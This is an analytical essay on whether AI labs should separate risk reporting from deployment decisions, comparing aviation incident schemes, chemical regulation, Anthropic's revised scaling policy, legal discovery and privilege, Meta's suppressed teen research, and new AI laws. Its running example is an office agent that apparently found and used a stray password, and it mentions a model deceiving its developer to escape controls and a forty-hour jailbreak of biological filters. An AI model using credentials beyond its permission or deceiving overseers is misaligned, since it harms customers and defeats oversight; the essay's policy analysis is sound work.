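England has focused on investigating a few cases in depth. Since October 2023, its Health Services Safety Investigations Body has had a legal duty to keep what witnesses tell it confidential, with limited exceptions. It publishes findings and recommendations but does not assign blame. In July 2025, a government-commissioned review recommended moving it into the Care Quality Commission, which inspects hospitals and can prosecute them. The move would reduce duplicated work, but it would put the confidential interviews and the power to punish inside one organisation, an arrangement the FAA avoided in 1976. There is no good evidence yet on whether the protected investigations have reduced harm.

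### Proposals for AI developers

Proposals for AI borrow from these schemes to different degrees. In March 2025, Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed standard reports for flaws in AI models, legal protection for the outside researchers who find them, and a central body to pass each report to every developer it might affect. That November, Kevin Wei and Lennart Heim studied incident reporting in nine safety-critical settings to draw lessons for AI. They examined whether reports should go to a regulator or another agency, cover near misses, and keep reporters anonymous.

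AI organisations have already begun to share some information about risks. In October 2024, MITRE, a nonprofit that also helps the FAA share aviation data, launched a scheme for organisations to exchange anonymised reports of AI incidents. In March 2025, the member companies of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that includes Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, agreed to tell each other about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying abilities in their most advanced models. Companies could use either arrangement to warn each other, which nobody did before the TWA crash. But a company has to decide to send the warning, so neither arrangement helps an employee whose managers don't want to send one.

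California requires the largest developers to report "critical safety incidents" to its emergency services office, usually within 15 days. Most of the incidents on its list involve actual harm, but one resembles a near miss. It covers a model that deceives its developer to escape controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially raises the risk of catastrophe. The state keeps the reports out of public records. Unlike the aviation scheme, which relies on trust, the law lets the state fine a company for failing to report.

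There does not yet seem to be a scheme in which staff at several AI labs report near misses confidentially to an outside body that has no power to punish them or approve the labs' models.

### How far does the comparison with aviation hold?

Leaving names out of reports may protect the tester less than the Las Vegas pilot, who was one of many thousands and was flying a common kind of approach into a busy airport. The tester may be one of eight people who worked on the office agent. If a report mentions a stolen password and two sightings in three hundred sessions, her manager can look up who ran those sessions, even without her name. The Air Force acknowledges in its rules that some accidents are too unusual or too well publicised to disguise.

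De-identification can also remove details that make a report useful. Aviation organisations would support NASA's scheme only if its database omitted the make and model of aircraft, which it did until 1995. Readers could not tell from the database whether twenty similar faults all involved the same type of aircraft. If a report on the office agent left out the AI model and the software it was using, an engineer at another lab would struggle to check whether her own agent had the same flaw.

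NASA also benefits from getting more than one report of the same hazard, since a second report about Las Vegas made the first more convincing. A new AI model may create a hazard that only one person has seen, so somebody must judge a single unverified report on its merits. The people best able to do that mostly work at the labs. Even when they agree that the hazard is real, they may have no fix as simple as repainting a runway marking.

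A lab could run its own scheme, as many airlines do under the FAA's *Aviation Safety Action Program* (2020). Its own experts could understand reports with the details left in. But *ASRS*, a NASA paper from about 2002, warns that staff may hold back in company schemes because of legal and financial liability, and that companies may be tempted to suppress information that embarrasses them or helps a competitor. AI labs, which compete at least as fiercely as airlines, could face the same temptation.

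The comparison with other industries works better after release. Once thousands of companies use the office agent, similar incidents will recur and many people will see them, so a report need not reveal who wrote it. Other labs' agents will probably have some of the same faults. An outside body could notice that three companies' agents had all searched for passwords, even if each company had treated its own case as an oddity.

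Before release, a lab is more like an air base, where investigators can't realistically hide who a witness is but can protect what she told them. The lab's investigators could give the session logs to everyone involved in the launch. They could also tell the executives that they expected the agent to behave worse on a customer's messier files, without saying that the tester had suggested this. If the executives guessed the source, they still could not use her statement against her in a performance review.

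She might still keep quiet to spare her colleagues, a motive that a pilot reporting a confusing runway marking rarely has.

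## What is lost when risk findings do not bind the decision?

NASA can warn an airport about a confusing runway marking, but it can't make anyone repaint it. Pilots trust NASA's reporting scheme partly because NASA has so little power. Opponents of separating risk discussion from deployment decisions see that as the problem. They fear that managers will ignore the findings, that the findings won't fit the choice managers face, that people will put less work into producing them, and that companies will use separation to escape their public promises.

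### Warnings that nobody has to act on

The US National Transportation Safety Board investigates crashes but can't regulate. Congress made it fully independent of the transport department in 1975, so its investigators can criticise regulators freely. After two commuter trains collided head-on in Connecticut in 1969, the board began calling for equipment that stops a train when the driver misses a signal. Congress required it only in 2008, after a collision in Los Angeles killed 25 people, and the railways finished installing it at the end of 2020. By the board's count, the equipment could have prevented 154 accidents that killed more than 300 people.

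The investigators gave this warning openly and without softening it, but that didn't make anyone spend the money. Even so, the board reports that recipients have acted on about four in five of its recommendations, although it can't enforce any of them. That figure may make the arrangement look better than it is, because it counts a new line in a manual the same as a new braking system. For an AI lab, the most dangerous recommendations to ignore are the expensive ones, such as delaying a launch.

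Collman, Rogero and Brewer, in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, describe an oil industry rule that makes warnings harder to ignore. Once a company has formally documented a risk, its managers must either sign for it or plan to reduce it. Under that rule, an executive who wanted to launch the office agent would have to sign for the risk that it uses other people's passwords. The three writers want much more than a signature. They think a lab's estimate of total risk should influence decisions at every level, and that the lab must be able to stop. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that expects superhuman AI to end in disaster, published their essay.

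A duty to respond probably discourages candour less than a duty to stop, since a manager who only has to sign has less reason to dispute the finding. The safety board's experience gives this some support. The transport secretary must reply to each of the board's recommendations within 90 days, and the board's investigators still write blunt ones. But they don't work for the railways, whereas the tester works for the company that wants to launch the agent.

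### Findings that don't fit the choice

Regulators of chemicals and food have argued for more than forty years about separating risk assessment from decisions. In the early 1980s, American industry groups wanted to take the assessment of suspected carcinogens away from the regulators and give it to a central panel of scientists. They suspected that officials who wanted to ban a chemical would exaggerate its dangers, whereas the usual worry about AI labs is that they will understate risks. Congress asked the National Research Council for advice.

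The council's 1983 report, *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government*, recommended that agencies clearly distinguish risk assessment from risk management, which is deciding what to do about a risk. It asked them to publish a written assessment before deciding how to regulate. But it advised against assigning the two tasks to separate institutions. If scientists and regulators don't talk to each other, regulators may misread the estimates and scientists may study chemicals that nobody plans to regulate. A separate panel would not have kept policy out of the science either, because someone would still have to make judgments that the data alone can't settle, such as whether benign tumours in rats count as evidence of cancer.

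By 2009, the council was worried that assessments took too long and helped too little. The Environmental Protection Agency had started assessing the solvent trichloroethylene in the 1980s and still hadn't finished. In *Science and Decisions*, the council recommended that officials first set out possible ways to reduce a hazard, and that scientists then design the assessment to compare them. The council kept the distinction from 1983 and warned managers not to steer the results towards the option they prefer.

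Suppose a separate risk team runs ten thousand sessions with the office agent and finds that it uses a stray password in one session out of 150. The executives are choosing between giving the agent a whole mailbox, giving it only the messages it needs for a task, and waiting until September, so they need to know how often it finds a password under each arrangement. If the team learns about these options only after testing, it has to start again or the executives have to guess.

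The European Union went further in separating risk assessment from decisions. During the mad cow disease crisis of the 1990s, the European Commission's veterinary advisers sat in the department that managed the beef market, and a parliamentary inquiry accused the Commission of putting that market before public health. In 2002, the EU created the European Food Safety Authority to assess risks, and left the decisions to the Commission and national governments.

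Regulators sometimes act quickly on risk findings that do not bind them. In May 2021 the European Food Safety Authority concluded that it could no longer consider titanium dioxide, a white colouring, safe in food, and the European Commission banned it as a food additive the following January. But when the authority published stricter methods in 2013 for judging whether pesticides harm bees, pesticide makers objected that hardly any product would pass, and EU governments never adopted the methods in full.

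Europe doesn't fully separate risk assessment from decision-making, because the Commission usually sends the authority the questions to assess. For genetically modified food, the Commission also has to explain any decision that departs from the authority's opinion. So the American and European systems differ less in practice than in formal structure, and in both, assessors know what decision they are informing. An AI lab could likewise tell its risk team which options are open without saying which one the executives prefer, though in a small company the team would probably find out.

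### Would people try less hard?

An engineer who expects a manager to file her report and forget it has little reason to spend a weekend checking the logs. In *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999), the psychologists Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock reviewed research on a related subject, accountability, which they defined as the expectation that one may have to justify one's beliefs or actions to others. They found that it improves judgement only in fairly narrow circumstances.

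People think most self-critically if they learn, before forming an opinion, that they will have to explain it. It also helps if they don't know what their audience thinks, and if the audience is well informed, has a legitimate reason to ask, and cares about accuracy and how they reached their conclusion.

In an experiment Tetlock published in 1983, people gave their opinions on subjects such as capital punishment and defence spending, expecting to justify them to a liberal, a conservative, or someone whose politics they didn't know. Those who knew the listener's politics moved their opinions towards the listener's, while the others thought about the subject in a more complex way, apparently because they had to prepare for objections from any direction. When people have already committed themselves to an opinion, expecting to justify it tends to make them put more effort into defending it.

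It also matters what people have to justify. Itamar Simonson and Barry Staw (1992) studied people who had put money into a product that then did badly. Those who expected others to judge how they made the decision then invested less in the failing product than those who expected others to judge the result. Accountability can even make judgement worse, because people who are trying hard may give weight to irrelevant details. It also can't give people knowledge they lack.

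These findings weaken the argument that people will prepare a risk report carefully only if it binds the decision. An analyst may work just as hard for a knowledgeable reviewer who asks how she chose her tests. A binding report goes to executives whose hopes for the launch are well known, and people tend to lean towards their audience's views when they know them. But the experiments measured how people thought about a task they already had. They can't show whether a lab would give a risk team enough staff, computing power and time if its report couldn't affect a launch.

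### How Anthropic divided its policy

Anthropic's policy change in February 2026 is the closest thing to a test of these arguments at an AI lab. The old policy matched dangerous abilities with safeguards, and implied that the company would pause if it couldn't put those safeguards in place. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, thought this one list was being used for three purposes, and Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) handles each one separately.

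| Job | Where Anthropic put it | What follows from a bad answer |
|---|---|---|
| Working out what would keep AI safe across the industry | Recommendations for all developers | Anthropic argues for them but doesn't promise to follow them alone |
| Describing how dangerous its own models are | Risk Reports | Two executives decide what to do |
| Pushing the company to improve its safeguards | A public list of goals, the Frontier Safety Roadmap | Anthropic has to admit that it missed a goal |

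Anthropic's main reason was competition. It argued that if it paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". It still promises to keep its existing protections against chemical and biological weapons. It also promises to delay a model that could automate AI research in two cases. The first is when it is clearly ahead of everyone else and can't make a strong case that the model is safe. The second is when all its competitors at that level have strong safety measures and it hasn't matched them. Neither case covers a close race against rivals that lack strong safety measures.

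Karnofsky's other reason, given in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, was that it would be easier to be honest in Risk Reports if reaching certain conclusions did not trigger severe self-imposed consequences. He had himself felt pressure to find that Anthropic's models were safe enough. He thought that under the old rules, staff would constantly have had to argue that a model was below a threshold or that its safeguards were good enough. A Risk Report is supposed to describe the level of risk, whatever it is, whereas people write a safety case to show that a system meets a standard.

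Drake Thomas, another Anthropic employee, also thinks the old approach distorted incentives. The change freed his and Karnofsky's employer from an expensive promise, and Karnofsky is married to the company's president, Daniela Amodei.

The Risk Report of August 2026 gives their argument some support. According to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic disclosed that the filters had been off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over 11 months, and it downgraded its February verdict. A company trying only to look good would have preferred to leave that out. But the policy requires Anthropic to report noteworthy departures from the safeguards it has described, so a rule partly explains this candour. A lab that doesn't have to act on a finding can still be required to disclose it.

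### What the old promises had achieved

Karnofsky also gives some of the best evidence against his own position. By his account, Anthropic's researchers prioritized its filters against jailbreaks largely because the old policy required them, and busy people in other departments helped because the goal was public and had the leadership's support. Later, when someone proposed weakening a filter or exempting a customer, colleagues often pointed out that the company would have to explain the change in its next public update.

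Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, doubted in the comments that the filters were much of a success. He thought anyone could get a dangerous answer with about ten hours' work, a small fraction of the time needed to build a weapon. Others replied that his example involved a chemical weapon, which the protections didn't cover at the time. One of the people behind the example added that the team later got past the biological filters too, in about forty hours, and that the flaw was fixed after they reported it. Karnofsky himself isn't sure the filters were worth the effort Anthropic put into them.

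The promises worked less well for security. Some staff thought Anthropic was trying to stop even its own skilled engineers from stealing a model, while others had a much easier goal in mind. Karnofsky worries that the company concentrated on a few prominent measures and neglected many duller ones. The urgency disappeared for the next level of safeguards, which seemed out of reach. He compares this to a runner, who will finish a five-kilometre race faster by trying for a personal record than for a world record.

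He thinks people will work towards an achievable goal if missing it would hurt their performance reviews, embarrass the company and annoy its leaders. He concedes that this is a weaker incentive than the prospect of having to stop training new models.

### The dispute over version 3

Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund of GovAI, an AI policy research organisation, disliked Anthropic's new policy at first. A pause would have shown the world that Anthropic thought the danger was serious. They point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that if a report calls the risk unacceptable and then justifies deployment anyway, it won't cause the same alarm. They also feared that other companies would weaken their promises without publishing anything like a Risk Report in return.

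Karnofsky doubts that a pause would have had that effect. When the evidence is inconclusive, which he calls the "grey zone", he expects that a company pausing alone would look deluded and its rivals would find it easier to raise money. He also believes that no leading AI company would pause for long because of a voluntary policy, and that little is lost by admitting this.

Williams and Freund came to accept much of this. They had never thought a pause was likely, partly because a clause in the old policy let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor went ahead without them. Using that clause would have given the company a reason to argue that its own models added little danger, even when they added a lot. They decided it was better to be honest about such limits than to keep a promise the company wouldn't follow. They still object that Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress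 and decides what to leave out of its public reports.

A LessWrong user called aysja raised a more awkward objection. If the thought of a pause had tempted Anthropic to understate its risks, aysja argued, that was a reason to doubt whether the company could govern itself, yet Anthropic responded by removing the pause. The temptation would remain, because the conflict between safety and commercial success will grow as models become more powerful. In 2025, Collman and colleagues had made a similar point about several labs' earlier policies, arguing that an honest estimate of total risk could frighten off investors and make politicians ask whether the labs should exist. A company cannot prevent those reactions by rewriting its own policy.

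Karnofsky replied that he had been describing psychological pressure, like the reluctance to admit a mistake, not pressure from executives. He did not think that feeling this pressure meant the company's governance had failed. He also denied that stricter promises are always less reckless. His reply addresses the charge of bad governance, but not the prediction that investors and customers will bring the pressure back.

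In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz complained that no step in the policy has to stop an unsafe model before release, and that the two executives can decide what they like regardless of what a Risk Report contains. He also worried that Anthropic would stop preparing for a pause and then find that it couldn't afford one. In an early version of the policy, Anthropic had promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause, but it had dropped that promise by 2025. Yet Mowshowitz agreed with Karnofsky that a report with no power to block anything is more likely to be honest and complete.

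His other post, *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), was about trust. Anthropic employees had told Habryka more than a dozen times that the old policy bound the company. Outsiders had relied on such assurances, and Mowshowitz thought Anthropic had broken a promise even if it was right to change the policy. He also considers public goals a weak way to hold a company to something it no longer wants to do. Karnofsky had never regarded the policy as binding in that way, and Habryka agrees that Karnofsky had been consistent about this. Thomas admitted that he and many colleagues had made the policy sound firmer than it was.

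Chris Painter of METR liked the new public reporting but warned of a "frog-boiling" effect, in which danger rises slowly and no single moment sets off an alarm. Under a fixed threshold, a company has to say on a particular day that something has changed. Karnofsky would answer that Anthropic still has to publish its view of the risk every few months, so outsiders can compare one report with the next.

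### What Anthropic has done since

Anthropic's record under the new policy is short, but it doesn't suggest that work on safeguards stopped when the threat of a pause went away. In February the company set a goal of finding jailbreaks with its own methods at least as well as the hundreds of outsiders it offers rewards to. It was only moderately confident of doing this by January 2027. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that the company met the goal on 6 October with an automated system. However, Anthropic chose the goal and judged the result itself, and the goal never required it to hold back a product.

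On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a pause in the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up, according to Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), citing the *Financial Times*, reported that Anthropic had activated part of its safety framework earlier that month. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time, when a company would least like to announce that its models had become more dangerous.

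If the policy led to the pause, it has more force than its critics expected. If Amodei simply chose to pause, Karnofsky can argue that a company may pause even if it never promised to. Mowshowitz wrote in April that a long and costly pause would prove him wrong about Anthropic, and that he would say so in public, but in early December the pause was only days old.

### How much separation is this?

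Anthropic weakened the automatic consequences of a bad finding, but it did little to separate the people who assess risk from those who decide on deployment. The same two executives decide whether the risk assessment is adequate and whether to deploy. In February, the policy required "separate internal reviewers" to criticise each draft. By July, in version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company promised only to seek internal feedback. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust normally hear about a Risk Report after the executives have approved it. They must approve it themselves only if Anthropic's case for going ahead depends heavily on how dangerous its rivals' models already are.

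The written record doesn't separate risk discussion from deployment decisions either. Each Risk Report has to explain whether the benefits of Anthropic's models justify their risks, so the same document describes a danger and defends the decision to accept it. The part of Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) on misaligned models is organized around eight claims, most of them reasons to think that the risk is low. This looks a lot like the safety case Karnofsky wanted to get away from. The report also has a section on what could be wrong with the argument, including the possibility that models are better at acting covertly than Anthropic believes.

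Risk findings still have some consequences under Anthropic's policy. Its threshold for automated research is a doubling of the pace of AI progress that plausibly comes from automation. Once that threshold is crossed, Anthropic must get an outside review if it has heavily redacted the public report, and must delay if it is far enough ahead and can't make a strong case for safety. The old pressure could return, because finding that a model had crossed the threshold could require a review or a delay. These judgments can also be close. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

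Employees and outsiders can check some of this. At least 200 employees see the full report and could object if the public version misled people. METR reviewed the August chapter on misaligned models in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could have vetoed the review or cut any part of it, but Anthropic did neither.

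The new policy gives the tester who wrote the note about the office agent one less reason to keep quiet, since a worrying Risk Report no longer leads so directly to a pause that could damage her employer. But the same people will read the report, hoping to find the same things in it. The policy lets them launch despite her warning as long as they explain their reasoning.

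## Do law and employment rules allow staff to write down what they fear?

Suppose the company launches the office agent despite the tester's warning, and a thief uses it to steal from a customer's payroll account. The customer sues, and the tester's note about the two sightings becomes evidence that the company knew of the danger before it sold the product. American law doesn't forbid her to write such a note, but it gives her employer a reason to prefer that she didn't, and her contract may limit who else can read it.

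### How a court obtains an internal memo

In a US civil case, each side can demand documents from the other before trial, in a stage called discovery. Under the federal rules, a party can ask for anything that is relevant to the dispute, isn't privileged, and is worth the trouble of producing given what is at stake. That covers drafts, emails and chat messages as well as formal reports. The customer's lawyers could ask for everything the company wrote about the agent and passwords, question the tester under oath, and demand records from outsiders who had evaluated the model.

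The company can't protect itself by deleting the note, because it has to preserve relevant records once it reasonably expects a lawsuit. If it destroys messages to keep them from the other side, the judge can tell the jury to assume they were damaging. A judge can keep trade secrets confidential during the case, but documents that lawyers show to a jury usually become public.

A written warning can also make losing a lawsuit more expensive. It can show that the company knew about a danger and went ahead anyway, which can look reckless rather than careless, and juries can punish recklessness with extra damages. In *Corporate Risk Analysis* (2000), the economist Kip Viscusi gave hundreds of mock jurors cases in which a company had left a hazard in place. They tended to punish companies that had first compared the cost of a safer design with the lives it would save. Real jurors hear far more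 evidence and argue with each other, so they may react differently, but a cautious lawyer would take the result seriously.

A warning that nobody answered is the most damaging document for a company, but records can also help it. If they show that engineers read the tester's note, ran ten thousand sessions and fixed the fault, the company's lawyers will want the jury to see them.

### What privilege covers

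Legal privilege is one ground for withholding relevant documents from the other side in a legal dispute. Attorney-client privilege covers confidential communications in which a client seeks or receives legal advice. The D.C. Superior Court's *Order Granting the District's Opposed Motion for an Order Finding No Privilege*, from a 2025 dispute with Meta, explains that courts should read this privilege narrowly and that whoever claims it must prove it applies.

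In *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981), the Supreme Court extended this privilege to what employees tell their company's lawyers so that the lawyers can advise the company, but not to the underlying facts. If the tester emails a company lawyer to ask whether the agent broke a computer-crime law when it used the password, her email is probably privileged. The customer's lawyers can still obtain the session logs and ask her under oath what she saw. Copying a lawyer on an ordinary note to the product manager wouldn't make that note privileged.

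Attorney-client privilege belongs to the company, which can give it up without asking the employee. The company usually loses the privilege by sharing a communication with an outsider, so a lab that shows METR its lawyers' emails may later have to hand them over to a plaintiff.

Work-product protection covers documents that a company or its representatives prepare because they expect litigation. The other side can still obtain the factual parts if it has a substantial need for them and cannot reasonably get the equivalent elsewhere. Courts protect lawyers' opinions much more strongly. A lab reviews a model's risks before launch to decide whether to launch it, so most of that work falls outside this protection.

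The legal protection for reports that lawyers commission is narrow. In 2019, hackers stole data on more than 100 million Capital One customers and applicants, and the bank's lawyers commissioned a report on the theft from Mandiant, a security company. A federal court ordered the bank to hand over the report in 2020, because the bank would have needed much the same report for business reasons. The bank already had Mandiant under contract, and had sent the report to about fifty employees, four regulators and an accountant.

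Lawyers have adapted to such rulings. Daniel Schwarcz, Josephine Wolff and Daniel Woods interviewed more than sixty people who deal with hacking incidents, including lawyers, investigators and insurers, for *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2023). They found that lawyers often told investigators not to recommend improvements, or limited which of the client's staff could see the findings. This separates risk discussion from later decisions in an unhelpful way, because the engineers who could prevent another attack learn less about what went wrong.

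### No general privilege for self-criticism

Companies have asked courts for a different privilege that would cover honest criticism of their own work, whether or not a lawyer took part. In an early success for this idea, *Bredice v. Doctors Hospital* (1970), a federal judge in Washington protected the minutes of meetings where doctors had reviewed a patient's care. He thought doctors would not criticise colleagues constructively if their words could be used in a malpractice suit.

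Most federal courts have since refused to extend this idea to company safety reviews. In *Dowling v. American Hawaii Cruises* (1992), an appeals court refused to protect the minutes of a ship's safety committee meetings held before an accident. The judges reasoned that companies have to review safety anyway to avoid expensive accidents and lawsuits, and that fear of disclosure rarely stops them. Two years earlier, the Supreme Court had rejected a similar privilege for the confidential letters universities use to decide which professors get tenure. The justices doubted that many academics would become less frank, and thought Congress was better placed to create such a privilege. Congress later created one for some hospital safety reports, but it has not done so for AI labs.

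Companies may keep holding reviews, as the judges in *Dowling* expected, but people may speak less freely in them. A lab can hold the meeting, discuss the agent's passwords for an hour and record only that "access issues" came up. Yet a broad privilege would seriously harm the customer whose payroll was stolen, who might never be able to prove that the company had known. US government agencies have a similar privilege. They can often withhold opinions and drafts that officials wrote before a decision, because officials need to discuss policy frankly. Courts have not given companies the same protection.

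### Meta's research on teenagers

In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former product manager at Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, gave Congress and journalists the company's internal studies of Instagram's effects on teenagers. In September 2025, other current and former employees told Congress that after Haugen's disclosures, Meta's lawyers had begun to screen, edit and sometimes veto research on children's safety in virtual reality. One of them, the researcher Jason Sattizahn, described an interview in Germany in which a teenager said that adults had sexually propositioned his younger brother. Sattizahn said his boss ordered the recording and notes deleted. Meta denied suppressing research. It said it had approved nearly 180 studies on social issues, including youth safety, since the start of 2022, and that privacy rules require it to delete data about children under 13 collected without a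 parent's consent.

The following month, Judge Yvonne Williams of the D.C. Superior Court ruled on four documents that Meta had handed over in a consumer-protection case and then taken back as privileged. They dated from November 2022 to July 2023, when Meta was already facing related lawsuits. In two of them, researchers passed on lawyers' advice to remove parts of a study showing that Meta knew teenagers were developmentally vulnerable, because government investigators could use those parts. A third described lawyers' efforts to block or redesign research on harm to teenagers' mental health. The fourth recounted legal advice about a presentation on teenagers' exposure to harmful content that researchers had planned to give to Meta's executives, so any cuts the lawyers made would have changed what the executives learned.

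Privilege doesn't protect a client who seeks legal advice to commit a crime or fraud, and courts in Washington extend this exception to some other serious misconduct. Williams found probable cause to apply it and ordered Meta to hand over the documents, but she said she had not decided whether Meta had done anything wrong.

Meta called the exchanges "routine, appropriate lawyer-client discussions" and said it had not deleted or destroyed any findings, according to Engadget's *Meta lawyers tried to block internal research showing teen harm, judge rules*. Stopping a researcher from overstating a result or drawing a legal conclusion may be a proper part of its lawyers' job. But Meta's answer doesn't fully address the complaint, because a finding can be kept on file and still be left out of the slides that executives see.

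Other judges have been more sympathetic to Meta. In January 2026 a federal judge in California held that the crime-fraud exception did not apply to certain Meta documents about research on young users, as Field (2026) reported in *No Crime-Fraud Exception For Meta Docs In Discovery Row*. In May, Magistrate Judge Peter Kang let Meta withhold messages in which its lawyers had urged changes to a slide deck, but ordered it to produce the deck as staff had first written it, according to the Daily Journal's *Judge rejects bid to pierce Meta privilege claims in social media MDL* (2026).

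Meta asked the D.C. Court of Appeals to overturn the disclosure orders in Washington and lost in July. According to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), which had supported Meta, the court found no "clear and indisputable error". That test is hard to meet, so the ruling doesn't fully endorse Williams's view. Company lawyers now have to advise researchers without knowing which court will eventually read the advice.

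School districts suing Meta in federal court made a related accusation in the *Plaintiffs' Corrected Omnibus Opposition to Defendants' Motions for Summary Judgment* (2025). According to a Reuters account of the filing, people who stopped using Facebook for a week in a 2020 Meta study reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness, and Meta then ended the project. One employee worried that keeping quiet would make the company look like tobacco firms that had hidden what they knew about cigarettes. Meta said it had stopped because the method was flawed, since people who already believed Facebook was bad for them might feel better because they expected to. That objection is sound, but Meta could have designed a better study if it wanted the answer.

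In March 2026, after a trial that examined many of Meta's internal messages and reports, a New Mexico jury found thousands of violations and set penalties of $375 million. The judge ordered another $567 million in August (ABC News, *A look at major lawsuits against Meta and other social media companies*, 2026). A day after the New Mexico verdict, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent and awarded $6 million to a young woman who said she had become hooked on their services as a child (ABA Journal, 2026). Meta appealed that verdict in July. On 26 August, it ended a trial in Oakland by agreeing to pay 47 states $17 billion and add protections for children (PBS News, *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*, 2026). Other reports put the total at up to $18 billion and the number of states at 48.

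Nobody can say how much of this money Meta would have saved if its researchers had never studied teenagers, because the juries also heard witnesses and evidence about the products themselves. A lawyer at an AI lab could reasonably conclude from these cases that asking fewer questions is safer. But New Mexico also accused Meta of concealing what it knew, so hiding research can lead to a new claim even if it weakens others.

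### The Federal Reserve's transcripts

The Federal Open Market Committee, which sets US interest rates, provides evidence that Meta's case can't of how ordinary discussion changes when people expect outsiders to read it. The committee used to record its meetings so that staff could write the minutes, and most members believed that staff then erased the tapes. In 1993, under pressure from Congress, chairman Alan Greenspan revealed that the Federal Reserve had kept transcripts going back to 1976. The committee agreed to publish the old transcripts and all future ones after about five years.

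This gave researchers a record of how members talked when they thought no outsider would ever read their words, and how they talked afterwards. In *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC* (2018), Stephen Hansen, Michael McMahon and Andrea Prat used a computer program to sort the words from meetings under Greenspan into topics. They expected two effects. Members who knew the public would judge them might prepare more carefully ("discipline"), but they might also avoid saying anything that could make them look foolish ("conformity").

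The researchers compared how much newer and experienced members changed after 1993, because a simple before-and-after comparison could have confused the effect of publication with changes in the economy and the committee's habits. Publication should have affected newer members more, because they had more of a reputation still to make, whereas a change in the economy should have affected everyone.

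Hansen and colleagues found both better preparation and more conformity among newer members after 1993. When the committee discussed the economy, these members covered more topics and cited more figures. When it moved on to choosing a policy, they joined in less, kept to fewer topics and sounded more like Greenspan. Newer members also became more influential, as measured by whether other members later took up the subjects they had raised, which suggested that the better preparation outweighed the conformity.

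An earlier study of the same change, Ellen Meade and David Stasavage's *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent* (2008), found that members became less willing to voice disagreement with Greenspan's proposals. Both findings can be true, because a well-researched opening statement can influence a meeting even if its author no longer argues with the chairman. Neither study shows whether the committee set better interest rates after the change.

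If lab staff expect outsiders to read what they write, they might therefore assess risks better but identify fewer of them, because a nervous newcomer is likely to keep a guess to herself. Lab staff also have more to fear than the economists did. Nobody was going to sue a committee member for misjudging inflation, and the public read the argument only after five years, when the decision was long past.

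Three weeks after each meeting, the committee also publishes minutes that give its conclusions, its reasoning and the range of opinions, without attaching names to them. The public has to wait years to find out who said what. AI laws similarly distinguish between publishing conclusions and exposing the deliberation behind them.

### What AI laws require

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026. New York's RAISE Act is due to take effect in January 2027. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, gives companies a voluntary way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed it, but Meta refused.

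| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk disclosure | Large developers publish a safety framework and, with each new frontier model, a summary of their catastrophic-risk assessments | Largely follows California, but with 72 hours to report a safety incident | Developers send the EU's AI Office a detailed report on each model and publish a summary where necessary |
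| Anonymous channel | Large developers must run one for staff who work on catastrophic risk | None in the Act itself | Companies should have channels that staff actually use; the AI Office also accepts anonymous reports |
| Retaliation | Forbidden against those staff if they report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law | Left to the state's general employment law | Signatories promise not to punish workers who take information about serious risks to the authorities |

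None of these rules requires a lab to publish its meeting notes or its staff's first guesses, so staff can speculate in private and the lab can publish only the resulting assessment. California also lets companies remove trade secrets and security details from what they publish, as long as they describe and justify the removals and keep the full version for five years.

A lawsuit could still expose the private discussion, and SB 53 gives lawyers another reason to look for it. The law forbids developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. An internal note that contradicts a published report could help prove a violation. A company can avoid such contradictions by correcting its reports, as the legislature intended, or by discouraging staff from writing such notes.

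California's anonymous channel addresses some of the problems that leave warnings unread. The company must give the person who reported a concern monthly updates on its response, and share the reports with its officers and directors at least quarterly. If a protected employee shows that her report contributed to the company's decision to punish her, the company must provide clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same without the report.

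But SB 53 protects employees who report dangers only if the risk is catastrophic, meaning that it could contribute to more than fifty deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The tester's two sightings of a stolen password would be hard to fit into that definition. The law also covers only employees responsible for dealing with the most serious safety incidents, so it would not help the salesperson who knows that the first customer keeps its payroll in the same folders, or a contractor who ran the tests. Older state laws protect employees who report illegal conduct, and New York's also covers contractors, but an agent can be dangerous without anyone having broken the law.

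Thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind argued in *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that ordinary whistleblower laws were inadequate because they focus on illegal activity, while many of the risks that worried the employees were not yet regulated. They asked companies to let staff raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation, and not to punish staff who went public after other routes had failed.

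### What employment contracts forbid

One month before that letter, Vox reported that OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise the company or mention that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, the researcher who later described the tests of GPT-4 in India, refused to sign although he believed he was giving up about 85 per cent of his family's wealth.

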